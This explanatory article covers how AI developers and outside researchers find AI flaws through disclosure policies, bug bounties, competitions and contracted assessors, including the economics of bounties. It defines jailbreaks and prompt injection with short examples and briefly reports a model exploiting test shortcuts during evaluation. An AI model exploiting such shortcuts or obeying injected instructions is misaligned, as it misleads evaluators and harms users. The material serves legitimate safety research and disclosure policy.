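# How companies and independent researchers work together to find AI risks and develop assurance methods

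## Who looks for faults from outside, and on what terms

AI developers, the companies that train or release AI models or build products on them, test their systems before the public uses them. Outsiders also test these systems, including university researchers, security professionals, hobbyists, nonprofits, government institutes and specialist evaluation firms. Some work under contract, some enter prize competitions, and some test through a subscription they buy. All of these testers look for flaws, which are conditions or behaviors that let a system violate a safety, security or other policy, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. For example, a tax assistant that invents deductions when someone writes to it in Polish has a flaw from the day it is released, even if nobody has yet written to it in Polish.

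A general-purpose model has more uses than any staff can test. Longpre (2025), a doctoral student at MIT, estimated in the talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* that such systems reach about a billion people in tens of languages, and doubted that the companies' testing teams include a fluent speaker of each. OpenAI told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that any one organization would struggle to hire world-class experts in every subject that bears on AI safety. Customers also use models in settings their developers didn't anticipate, where developers are especially likely to miss critical flaws, according to Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report flaws in AI systems.

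Developers also have reasons to look less hard than they could and to publish less than they find. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They scored each for detail on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. On a scale from 0 to 3, the developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and the outside evaluations 2.64. Part of that gap probably comes from the sampling, because an outside paper was included only if it evaluated one of these subjects, while a release report scored zero on every subject it left out. The scores also don't measure whether the evaluations were sound. The ten interviews that Reuel and colleagues held with people at developers are better evidence of motive. One interviewee said that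 evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because the subject had become touchy.

Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from responding to reports of faults. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite legal scholars' warning that a written record of a known risk can help a plaintiff prove negligence. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address with evidence that its model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This one case doesn't show why the company didn't respond. Gleave also has a stake in the matter, because he runs a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

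Outsiders often lack access, money and legal protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed leading companies' rules and found that their terms of service forbade research into most sensitive flaws. It reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly shut out an artist investigating plagiarism in its images. Some companies ran access programs for researchers, but the authors and their colleagues had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an applicant get in. That impression rests on informal conversations among people who had chosen to do such work, so it leaves out anyone who gave up earlier.

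Complaints of this kind led researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, to hold a virtual workshop on outside evaluation on October 28, 2024. Ruth Appel, a Stanford researcher, wrote it up for the blog Freedom to Tinker. In her keynote, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind had once worked as a penetration tester, hired by companies to break into their systems, and had followed settled rules about whom to tell of a weakness and when. But when he found a weakness in an AI model, he wrote a paper and posted it online. Many speakers wanted legal and technical protection for outside evaluators, more standardized procedures, and a shared vocabulary.

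### Security vulnerabilities and safety flaws

The vocabulary causes trouble because the same finding can fall inside or outside a company's rules depending on what it is called. Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. If a customer can get it to display another customer's statement, the chatbot has a security vulnerability. MITRE, the US nonprofit that manages the standard catalog of software vulnerabilities, uses "vulnerability" only for weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the chatbot instead explains how to make a nerve agent, it has a safety flaw, even though nobody has broken in and no data has leaked. According to Freedom to Tinker, Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, told the workshop that AI security protects the system from the outside world, while AI safety protects the outside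 world from the system.

There is less agreement on what counts as a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines it as any unexpected behavior outside the intent and scope that the developer has defined for the model. A referee can check a complaint against that stated intent and scope, but a developer could reduce what counts as a flaw by declaring more limitations in advance. The paper tries to prevent this by allowing common but unforeseen uses to be added to the scope later. The 2026 definition by Longpre and colleagues also covers breaches of implicit policies, so a developer gains nothing by leaving a rule unwritten, but there is more argument about what the rule was.

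Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to learn how it fails. For example, a bank employee might try to talk the bank's chatbot into a bogus refund. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a model that refuses to write a scam email might write one when the request is reworded. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, so the same pattern can get a model to help with scams, poisons and malware. A transferable flaw also affects other developers' systems, as when a jailbreak written for one company's chatbot works on a rival's.

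Testers differ in how much of a system they can see. A subscriber who can only send inputs and read outputs has black-box access. Someone who downloads an open model such as Meta's Llama has white-box access, because they can also inspect its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Assurance, the broadest term, means producing evidence that others can rely on about whether a system or a developer's practices meet stated safety claims, as a crash-test rating does for car buyers.

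### Five routes

The simplest way for outside researchers to take part is to test a publicly available product and publish the results without asking the developer's permission. Longpre and Kapoor's group observed that such work clustered on OpenAI's models, which many people use, and on Llama, which researchers can run on their own machines without an account that the developer could suspend.

A researcher who wants to tell the company before anyone else looks for its vulnerability disclosure policy. This is a published statement of which reports the company accepts, how to submit them and what rules apply, without a promise of payment. A student who stumbled on the leaking bank chatbot would look there for an address to send a report to. Some policies contain a safe harbor, in which the company promises not to sue researchers who follow the rules (a legal safe harbor) or not to suspend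 their accounts (a technical one). *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found no reporting channel at 36% of 264 AI vendors.

In a bug bounty, a company pays for valid reports of flaws, for example a fixed sum for each working way to read another user's messages. The offer can be permanent or last for a limited time. Bounties for AI safety flaws tend to require secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that both require a non-disclosure agreement.

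In a competition, an organizer sets the target, rules and scoring. At the hacker conference DEF CON 32, the organizers of a red-teaming event paid for well-documented reports that a model had violated statements in its model card, which describes its intended use and limits. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, by one of the organizers, describes the event. Governments also take part. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped run and judge a contest on AI agents held by the company Gray Swan, Professional Security reported.

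A developer can arrange for an outside assessor, a person or organization it does not employ, to test a system or review its safety practices. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, has done this for OpenAI. A few assessors are embedded, meaning they work on the developer's premises with access to some internal systems and staff. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors have received early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's written reasoning. OpenAI offers all of them payment that never depends on the result, and some decline it. OpenAI also reviews and approves what they publish. It calls this work third-party assessment, but Longpre classes OpenAI's network of invited red teamers as second-party testing and reserves "third party" for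 people who need no invitation.

The table sets out the usual terms, from which individual programs depart.

| Route | Who chooses the target | Who pays | What the tester can see | Who decides on publication | Who bears the legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited research | The researcher | The researcher, an employer or a grant-maker | The public product, plus the weights of an open model | The researcher | The researcher |
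| Report under a disclosure policy | The researcher, within the company's scope | Nobody | The same as in unsolicited research | The researcher, after an agreed wait | The researcher, except where a safe harbor applies |
| Bug bounty | The company | The company, for valid reports only | Usually what a customer sees | Often the company, through a non-disclosure agreement | The researcher, for anything outside the rules |
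| Competition | The organizer, often with developers | The organizer or sponsors | Whatever the organizer sets up | The organizer, through the rules | The entrant, for anything outside the rules |
| Contract as outside assessor | The company and the assessor | Usually the company | Sometimes unreleased models, versions with fewer safeguards, or written reasoning | The company, by review and approval | The assessor, chiefly for breach of confidence |

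Outsiders generally give up the choice of what to test and the freedom to publish in exchange for money and access. Open models are the exception because anyone can download the weights without signing a contract.

### What carries over from software security

Most of these arrangements come from software security. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a fault privately to the vendor, who gets time to repair it before the public learns of it. The wait is usually 90 days, according to Longpre and colleagues' safe harbor proposal. If a vendor stops answering, some finders publish anyway. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* accepts this but advises them to send the vendor a draft first. A set publication date gives the vendor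 a reason to act, which an open-ended non-disclosure agreement removes.

Bounties are the other practice borrowed from software security. According to Longpre's talk, Google alone paid $12 million in a single year for reports of software flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI have welcomed bounties for finding ways around AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they also cautioned that sorting the reports can take a great deal of work and that having a program does not by itself make a model safer.

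Speakers at the 2024 workshop disagreed about how closely AI testing resembles software testing. Casey Ellis, founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, thought that finding AI vulnerabilities was very similar to finding software vulnerabilities. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon said that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Chowdhury considered AI evaluation more complex than software testing. McIlvenny's estimate is consistent with both views, because an AI product contains a lot of ordinary software around the model, and ordinary methods work on that software. They work less well on the model itself, for three reasons.

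Outputs vary from run to run, so a single bad answer may prove little. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which everyone expects to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is nearly useless, but a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. Some outputs are unacceptable even once. For faults between those extremes, the finder needs statistics, and a vendor can reject a sound report by saying that the system is working within its normal error rate, which outsiders cannot check. The organizers at DEF CON 32 therefore asked for a set of test cases to support each report. A company can also change a hosted model without notice, after which nobody outside can reproduce the fault.

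Many flaws are also hard to patch one at a time. A programmer can correct the line of code that lets an attacker into a database, but fixing a model may mean retraining it, altering its design or narrowing its purpose. In December 2025 the NCSC warned that prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read, may never be fully preventable (summarized in ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches*, 2025). Google has similarly argued that disclosure programs are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, saying that some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, a company can hardly begin repairing a flaw it has not heard of, so slow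 repair is a better reason to wait longer before publication than to have no reporting channel.

Present reporting arrangements work worst when the same flaw affects several developers. A 2026 study by Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors. The finder has to notify each company separately, on forms that ask for 7 to 53 pieces of information. A bounty's non-disclosure agreement may leave it unclear whether the finder is even allowed to do this. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centers that route reports by label, so that Meta, for example, would receive everything marked "Llama 3.3". FLARE-AI, a tool that Longpre, Zhu and their co-authors built, sends one report to several recipients at once. One recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts can then arrange disclosure with the affected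 companies, as Carnegie Mellon University explained in July 2026. The tool's effect on the number of reports and the speed of repairs has not yet been measured.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Evidence about the five routes comes from different methods. Economic theory predicts how a reward or fee should change behavior under stated assumptions, so it can expose a bad incentive but not measure its effect in practice. Company policies and laws establish what a developer has promised or is legally required to do, though researchers may be treated better or worse than that. Competitions let many people attack the same targets under the same rules, which makes them good for proving that a flaw exists and for comparing models, but a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter the flaw. Bounty records show which flaws companies thought worth paying for and omit those that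 finders sold elsewhere, posted publicly or kept to themselves.

Case reports by contracted and embedded assessors show what a particular team found with particular access. A successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but a team that finds none has shown only that it did not get through with the time and tools it had. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that a test using only simple prompting cannot support a claim about resistance to experts. Results can also overstate what a model can do. METR's first result for GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the figure fell to about 6 hours when human reviewers discounted the runs in which the model had exploited a shortcut in the test.

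A field experiment on auditors can come closer to showing cause and effect. Researchers can change how some auditors get their work and pay, leave the rest alone, and compare the reports to see how those arrangements affect the findings. Applying the result to AI also requires an argument that AI assessors would respond as those auditors did.

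## How payment affects whether faults are found

A bounty leads to the discovery of a flaw only if someone decides to look for it. Economists assume that a hunter, meaning anyone who searches for flaws in the hope of a bounty, takes part if they expect the reward to be worth more than what they give up to search, which is mostly time. The expected reward depends on how many other people are searching, because companies normally pay only the first person to report a flaw.

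### The decision to search

Suppose that n hunters look for the same flaw, and that each has a probability p of finding it regardless of how the others do. All of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The company then pays one prize. Since the hunters are equally good, each is equally likely to collect it, and a single hunter's chance of payment is:

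(1 − (1 − p)^n) / n

Suppose each hunter has a 10% chance of finding the flaw (p = 0.1), searching costs each of them $1,500, and the prize is $25,000. A lone hunter would win $2,500 on average, so searching is worth the cost. With 11 hunters, the average falls to about $1,560 each. A twelfth would lower it to about $1,495, which is less than the cost of searching, so entry stops at 11. The chance that at least one of the 11 finds the flaw is 69%. If the company doubles the prize to $50,000, entry stops at 32 hunters and the chance rises to 97%.

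Doubling the prize from $25,000 to $50,000 raises the chance that someone finds the flaw by 28 percentage points, much less than the first $25,000 does. It also raises the company's average payout from about $17,000 to about $48,000. On those figures, the larger prize is worthwhile only if missing the flaw would cost the company more than about $111,000. If everyone who finds the flaw reports it, the larger prize also increases the expected number of duplicate reports from 0.4 to 2.2.

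In *Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023) analyzed a more general version, in which hunters have different costs and know only their own. They proved that even an unlimited crowd may miss the flaw, unless some people can search at no cost, because the prize can cover the costs of only a limited number of hunters. In the worked example, the hunters' combined winnings can't exceed $25,000, so at most 16 people could cover a cost of $1,500 each, however many the company invites.

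Inviting more people can even lower the chance that a flaw is found. In a simple example, anyone who searches is certain to find the flaw, the prize is $25,000, and search costs are spread evenly between $15,000 and $17,500. A single invited hunter always searches, because the prize exceeds the cost. If two hunters are invited and both search, each can expect only $12,500 on average, which is less than the cost of searching. If both reason in the same way, each searches two times in three, so one time in nine neither searches and the flaw is missed.

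### When hunters try the same ideas

The basic calculation assumes that each new hunter has an independent 10% chance of finding a fault, which isn't true of hunters who have learned the same methods and use the same tools. The table varies only how much the searches overlap, keeping the cost at $1,500 and each hunter's chance at 10%.

| How the hunters search | Prize of $25,000 | Prize of $50,000 |
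|---|---|---|
| Independently | 11 hunters, 69% chance of discovery | 32 hunters, 97% |
| With shared methods that can reach the flaw half the time, and then give each hunter a 20% chance | 6 hunters, 37% | 16 hunters, 49% |
| Identically, so that all find it or none does | 1 hunter, 10% | 3 hunters, 10% |

If everyone searches in the same way, doubling the prize pays for two more people to repeat the first person's work. When their methods partly overlap, no prize can raise the chance of finding the fault above 50%. A company that wants to know whether its tax assistant invents deductions in Polish would do better to recruit one Polish speaker than to double the reward for a crowd that writes in English.

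Doubt that there is anything to find also discourages hunters. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes that companies plant bugs in a program, so that hunters can win a reward even if real flaws are scarce.

### Evidence from software bounties

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues collected the published rewards of 35 public programs on the bounty platform HackerOne. A program with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. The worked example showed diminishing returns because it follows one flaw, while a real program contains many, and a newcomer may find different ones. Each hunter found only a limited number of bugs in any one program. Maillart and his co-authors concluded that people find the bugs their own skills and habits equip them to find, then struggle to find more. They advised programs to focus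 on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who had done well.

Their data fit that explanation but don't prove it. A big, badly written website would attract many hunters and yield many bugs even if all the hunters thought alike. The dataset also covers only rewards, so it leaves out people who searched and found nothing.

The same study found that hunters move on to newer programs. Most discoveries came within weeks of a program's launch, and the rate then fell slowly, to about 40% of its earlier level after ten times as long. In a regression on 1,212 monthly observations, each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Sridhar's later thesis on HackerOne data, *Hacking for Good*, also found that new programs took reports from old ones, but the article based on it found no statistically significant effect.

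*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of how bug bounty hunters respond to price. Ng worked at HackerOne, and the data covered both private and public programs, with more than 3,800 monthly observations from August 2014 to January 2020. Sridhar and Ng estimated a price elasticity of supply between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median program, meaning that a 10% larger bounty would bring only 1 to 2% more valid reports. The median program received four valid reports a month, so doubling its bounty would add about half a report a month.

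There are reasons to think this estimate is too low. Sridhar and Ng used instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate changes in a cause that come from outside the system. For example, they used news of data breaches to predict how many companies would start programs. But they didn't do the same for bounty size, and they had no measure of how severe each bug was or how much software each program covered. Companies pay more for severe bugs, which take longer to find, so a program with high bounties may receive few reports because only hard bugs are left. Sridhar and Ng thought they had probably underestimated the response to bounty size.

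In July 2024 Google raised its top reward for bugs in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for its least sensitive systems unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) used Google's records to compare the 18 months before the change with the six months from July onward. The data covered 957 bugs from 487 hunters, after duplicates were removed.

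| Type of bug | Change in bugs per month | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 to 48.3 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 to 4.7 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| In the most sensitive systems | Up by 3.0 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The overall figure is close to Sridhar and Ng's, but the response was far stronger for the bugs whose rewards rose most. The entry model may explain why. If a flaw costs only $300 to look for, more than 80 people would search for it at a prize of $25,000, and one of them would almost certainly find it, so doubling the prize would add almost nothing. If the search costs $4,000, nobody starts at $25,000, because a lone searcher can expect to win only $2,500 on average. At $50,000, five people search, and there is a 41% chance that at least one of them finds the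 flaw. An average over all reports consists mostly of easy finds, so it hides the larger effect that rewards have on hard ones.

The number of new hunters per month hardly changed, but a small group of very productive newcomers arrived. Established hunters shifted toward more valuable targets, while the share of bugs from one of the middle tiers fell by half. HackerOne's program managers had told Sridhar and Ng to expect something like this. They said that price matters little to beginners but does matter to the best hunters, who have other offers.

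Wang and colleagues worked at Google, and their study was not an experiment. There was no significant increase in two Google programs whose rewards stayed the same, which makes a general boom in bug hunting a less likely explanation. But the estimate for the most sensitive systems is based on only a handful of bugs, so its uncertainty interval is very wide. The test for a sudden jump in July was significant for bugs in those systems but not for all bugs together. When Wang and colleagues excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got a separately advertised program that October, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in valuable bugs remained.

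### Motives other than money

Sridhar and Ng took the weak response to price as a sign that hunters work largely for other reasons, such as experience, reputation or a wish to help. But when Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked hunters directly, in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, money and the chance to learn came out as the most important benefits, and reputation came near the bottom. The worst problem was communication, such as companies not replying or disputing how serious a bug was. The researchers had 56 hunters list what mattered to them, asked 159 to rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24.

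Both findings could be true. Most hunters work part time and about a quarter are full-time students, according to figures Sridhar and Ng cite. A student who already spends every free evening hunting for money can't hunt much more when the pay goes up. The survey may also understate how much reputation matters, since people don't readily admit to wanting it. Most of the hunters who rated the factors probably joined the survey through messages sent to hunters with a public bug report and an open Twitter account, so they already had some reputation.

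Publication and employment matter to at least some hunters. Interest in companies on HackerOne rose sharply when they began to publish the vulnerabilities that hunters had found. Uber designed its 2016 program partly to pick people to hire, and Maillart and colleagues warned that this could put off hunters who didn't expect a job offer. Concern about harm is harder to measure. Sridhar and Ng list altruism as a possible motive but have no data on it.

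In the entry model, these benefits lower the effective cost of searching. If each hunter values what they learn at $500, whether or not they find anything, the effective cost falls to $1,000. At the $25,000 prize, 22 people take part instead of 11, and the chance of discovery rises from 69% to 90%. A company that makes hunters sign a non-disclosure agreement takes away the benefit of publishing, so it may have to offer more money to attract the same people.

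### Attackers and the cost of sorting reports

Flaws are also valuable to people who would exploit them. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a race in which bounty hunters and attackers look for the same severe bugs. In the model, a higher bounty makes hunters search harder, so they find the bugs first more often. How much this protects anyone depends on how often the two sides would have found the same bugs. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites research by RAND, a US research organization, that put the rate at which two parties find the same vulnerability at under 1% within 90 days and about 40% over 14 years. A bounty paid today will therefore rarely remove a bug that an attacker would have used next month, though it may well remove one that an attacker would have used within a decade.

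Some hunters could also sell to exploit brokers, who buy undisclosed vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues report that these brokers tend to offer far more than bounty programs, sometimes by orders of magnitude, but only for a narrow range of bugs. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, has suggested that this is because criminals can easily turn a bank's flaws into cash. Banks may also have better security, and the data can't separate the two explanations. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, a summary of work with researchers from MIT and Harvard, concluded that price alone doesn't control this market, and that paying for better discovery tools is a more efficient way for defenders to reduce attackers' stock of bugs.

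Running a bounty program also costs more than the prizes, because someone has to read every report, including duplicates and worthless ones. On HackerOne, public programs attracted 3.5 times as many hunters as invitation-only ones, but roughly ten times as many invalid reports. In one analysis that Sridhar and Ng cite, the average program cost $85,000 a year for 156 vulnerabilities, or about $545 each, excluding platform fees and the staff time spent sorting reports.

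Sorting may be a heavier burden for reports about AI behavior. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that offered rewards for clear, reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. It received 295 submissions in five weeks and rewarded nine. The organizers wanted examples that would convince the public as well as specialists, so the other 286 weren't necessarily wrong, but someone still had to assess them.

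Companies and platforms try to limit the number of reports, partly because so many are now AI-written, by requiring a working demonstration or a deposit with each submission. These requirements burden honest hunters but not attackers. In the worked example, $500 of extra work per hunter cuts the number of hunters from 11 to 5 and the chance of discovery from 69% to 41%. Oyama and his co-authors added such a cost to their model of the race between hunters and attackers. With their illustrative numbers, a rule that shrank the pool of expert hunters from about 26 to 9 left the company worse off if reports were cheap to process and better off if they were expensive. The remaining hunters each succeeded more often, so a platform that tracked only their success rates would think the rule was working. However, the model includes no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main intended benefit of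 these rules.

### What changes with AI safety flaws

People who look for jailbreaks weigh cost against reward, just as people who look for software bugs do, and overlapping ideas waste money in both cases. The reward for a jailbreak is harder to predict. Software companies can rate a vulnerability on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and Google publishes a table of maximum rewards by type of bug and sensitivity of the system. AI developers don't appear to share any such scale for safety flaws. A reviewer might have to rank a jailbreak that reliably produces scam emails against one that produces part of a recipe for poison one time in fifty.

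Developers can't use existing benchmarks to work out what one bounty hunter's report is worth. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how well a system's safeguards withstand attacks. An earlier version compared how often a system gave acceptable answers to ordinary test prompts with how often it did so after testers applied known jailbreak techniques to the same prompts. Such a score helps a buyer compare two chatbots.

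Uncertainty about grading discourages hunters from searching. Suppose they think reviewers are equally likely to value a flaw at $10,000 or $25,000. The expected prize is then $17,500, so only four people search and the chance of discovery falls to 34%.

A larger difference is who suffers if nobody finds the flaw. Oyama and colleagues point out that even in ordinary software, a company's own losses are only part of the damage, because a breach also hurts its users. A safety flaw can do most of its damage to people who have never used the product, such as the victims of a fraud that a chatbot helped to plan.

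Suppose a flaw would cost its developer $50,000 in lost business and legal fees, and would cost fraud victims $1 million. The developer benefits from offering the $50,000 prize instead of the smaller one only if its own losses would exceed about $111,000, so it offers the smaller prize. The flaw then goes unfound 31% of the time, compared with 3% under the larger prize. If the developer repairs every flaw it learns of, the larger prize would on average save the victims about $280,000 and add $31,000 to the payout. Liability or regulation could give the developer a reason to offer the larger prize by making it bear more of the victims' losses.

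Flaws that affect several companies' systems widen the gap. If the same jailbreak works on five companies' chatbots, the company that pays for the report considers only the harm to itself, although the other four could also use the information. A developer that weighs only its own losses would also tend to buy reports of some kinds of flaw and neglect others. Longpre and colleagues found that current AI bounty programs leave some risks uncovered, though this could also be because safety flaws are hard to grade.

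Raising a public prize can add risk, because each person who succeeds then knows a working jailbreak. For flaws that could help someone build a weapon, a developer may reasonably prefer to pay a few vetted people more. However, people chosen this way may have similar training and miss the same flaws.

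## What company reporting policies accept

A reward brings in reports only of the kinds of flaw that a company accepts. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which found that 36% of AI vendors have no reporting channel, also examined what the rest accept. The researchers took product lists from Gartner, a market research company whose customers use the lists to choose software. The lists covered nine categories, including general-purpose models, coding assistants and data science platforms. Merging each company's products into one entry gave 264 vendors. The researchers then looked for each vendor's policy as someone reporting a flaw would, in the security contact files that some websites publish, on bounty platforms, through search engines and on the company's own site.

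The researchers found 168 policy documents, and 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws in theirs. From those 48 vendors' policies, they took 422 passages and labeled each by subject, such as a type of flaw the vendor accepts or its reason for refusing one. Two of the researchers independently labeled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). One of them then labeled the rest. The sample leaves out many small companies that build products on someone else's model. A preliminary look suggested that these companies hadn't yet begun to address AI flaws in their policies, so the figures for the whole industry are probably worse.

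Of the 264 vendors, 40% run a bug bounty, 16% have a disclosure policy but no bounty, and another 8% give only a contact address. Only 18% mention AI flaws anywhere in these documents. Companies that make general-purpose models do better, with only 8% lacking a reporting channel and 48% mentioning AI. Data science platforms do worst. About 68% have no channel, perhaps because attackers find these products harder to reach than a public chatbot.

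Policies that mention AI are about twice as likely as other policies to state how soon the company will respond (65% vs. 31%) and more than three times as likely to contain a safe harbor clause (67% vs. 18%).

### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues call 46 of the vendors proactive because their policies tell finders what to do with an AI flaw. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain which ones qualify, often with examples or testing guides. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or types of flaw to an existing list. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, exclude problems with model behavior from their main program and instead take those reports, without paying for them, through a form or email address. Proactive vendors may still exclude a lot. For example, Google is in the most encouraging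 group but doesn't offer rewards for jailbreaks.

The largest group, 115 vendors, is silent on AI. A silent vendor may still accept a report under its general rules. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, doesn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through the assistant. For 49 of the silent vendors, the bounty platform that hosts the policy has added AI categories to its submission form. A hunter can select "prompt injection" without knowing whether the vendor will consider the report.

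The remaining 103 vendors are classed as restrictive, but only seven explicitly refuse AI reports. Tripadvisor has refused them since December 2018, and the bank Nubank describes its refusal as temporary. The researchers found no reporting channel for the other 96, some of which may be young companies that haven't set one up yet.

### Which flaws are in scope

The 48 vendors' policies mention specific AI flaws 140 times and accept them in 94 of those cases (67%). The acceptance rate varies widely by type of flaw. The percentages below are based on Piao and colleagues' published counts because the figures in their text vary slightly between passages.

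| Flaw named in the policy | Mentions | In scope | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Actions the user isn't authorized to take | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model's weights or design from outside) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from) | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
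| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

These rates are based on small numbers. If one more vendor had accepted hallucinations instead of excluding them, the rate for hallucinations would have doubled. The rates also leave out every vendor that doesn't name the flaw. Ten of the 264 vendors accept reports of harmful output, a much smaller share than the 45% rate suggests. Piao and colleagues estimate that only 5% of vendors accept reports about content safety, meaning discrimination, toxic content or misinformation.

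Vendors most readily accept flaws that they define by the security rule broken. Some findings fit more than one row of the table. If a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant forward another customer's invoice, the finder can report it as prompt injection or as unauthorized access to data. The vendor is more likely to accept the second description and can also see from it why the flaw matters. Someone whose chatbot invented a court case can't report it as unauthorized access, because nobody gained access to anything they shouldn't have.

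### Why vendors turn reports away

Eight vendors exclude certain AI flaws because the flaws have no demonstrable effect on security, and seven because they consider the behavior normal for a language model. Five object that the results can't be reproduced reliably, four accept the risk because they consider it low, and two argue that no direct fix exists. Amazon, for example, thinks hallucinations may raise only questions of responsible use. OpenAI has called misinformation "strictly out of scope" for its bounty because solving it takes research and a broader approach.

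Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the session of the user who carries them out, and because preventing all of them "may be completely infeasible". It directs reports of abuse to a separate channel because, it says, abuse risks often come with a product's features.

The point about sessions is sound if the question is whether one user can attack another user's account, but a jailbreak can also harm people outside the session. For example, a fraudster can jailbreak a chatbot in his own session to write extortion letters to other people. The second reason is a fair objection to paying for every new jailbreak, since the supply might be endless. But neither that nor the slowness of repairs is a good reason to refuse reports altogether.

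Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports and public submissions. Discrimination and toxic content account for 26% of the incidents and misinformation for 15%. Together, these content safety categories make up 41%, slightly short of the majority they reported. Another 25% fall under a broad heading for system failures and limitations. They also concluded that few vendors accept reports about content safety.

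Even 41% may be too high as a share of all harm, because journalists cover misinformation, while a company may fix a security hole without publicizing it. A count of incidents also doesn't show how many an outside report would have prevented, since the developer may already have known that its image generator produced stereotypes. Piao and colleagues recommend only that vendors track safety problems through dedicated channels and share data with researchers. The evidence is strong enough to support that recommendation, but it doesn't show that a bounty would reduce misinformation.

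Academic security research has similar gaps. The team also classified papers published at four security conferences between 2020 and 2024 (260 according to its abstract, 359 according to its methods section). More than half concerned technical attacks on models, such as extraction and poisoning. Security conferences would naturally select such papers, and work on discrimination more often appears elsewhere. Vendors were slow to adopt even the technical findings. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor listed extraction as in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. They might have accepted a report earlier under their general rules, but a finder would have had to guess whether extraction qualified.

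### Reporting a flaw that several developers share

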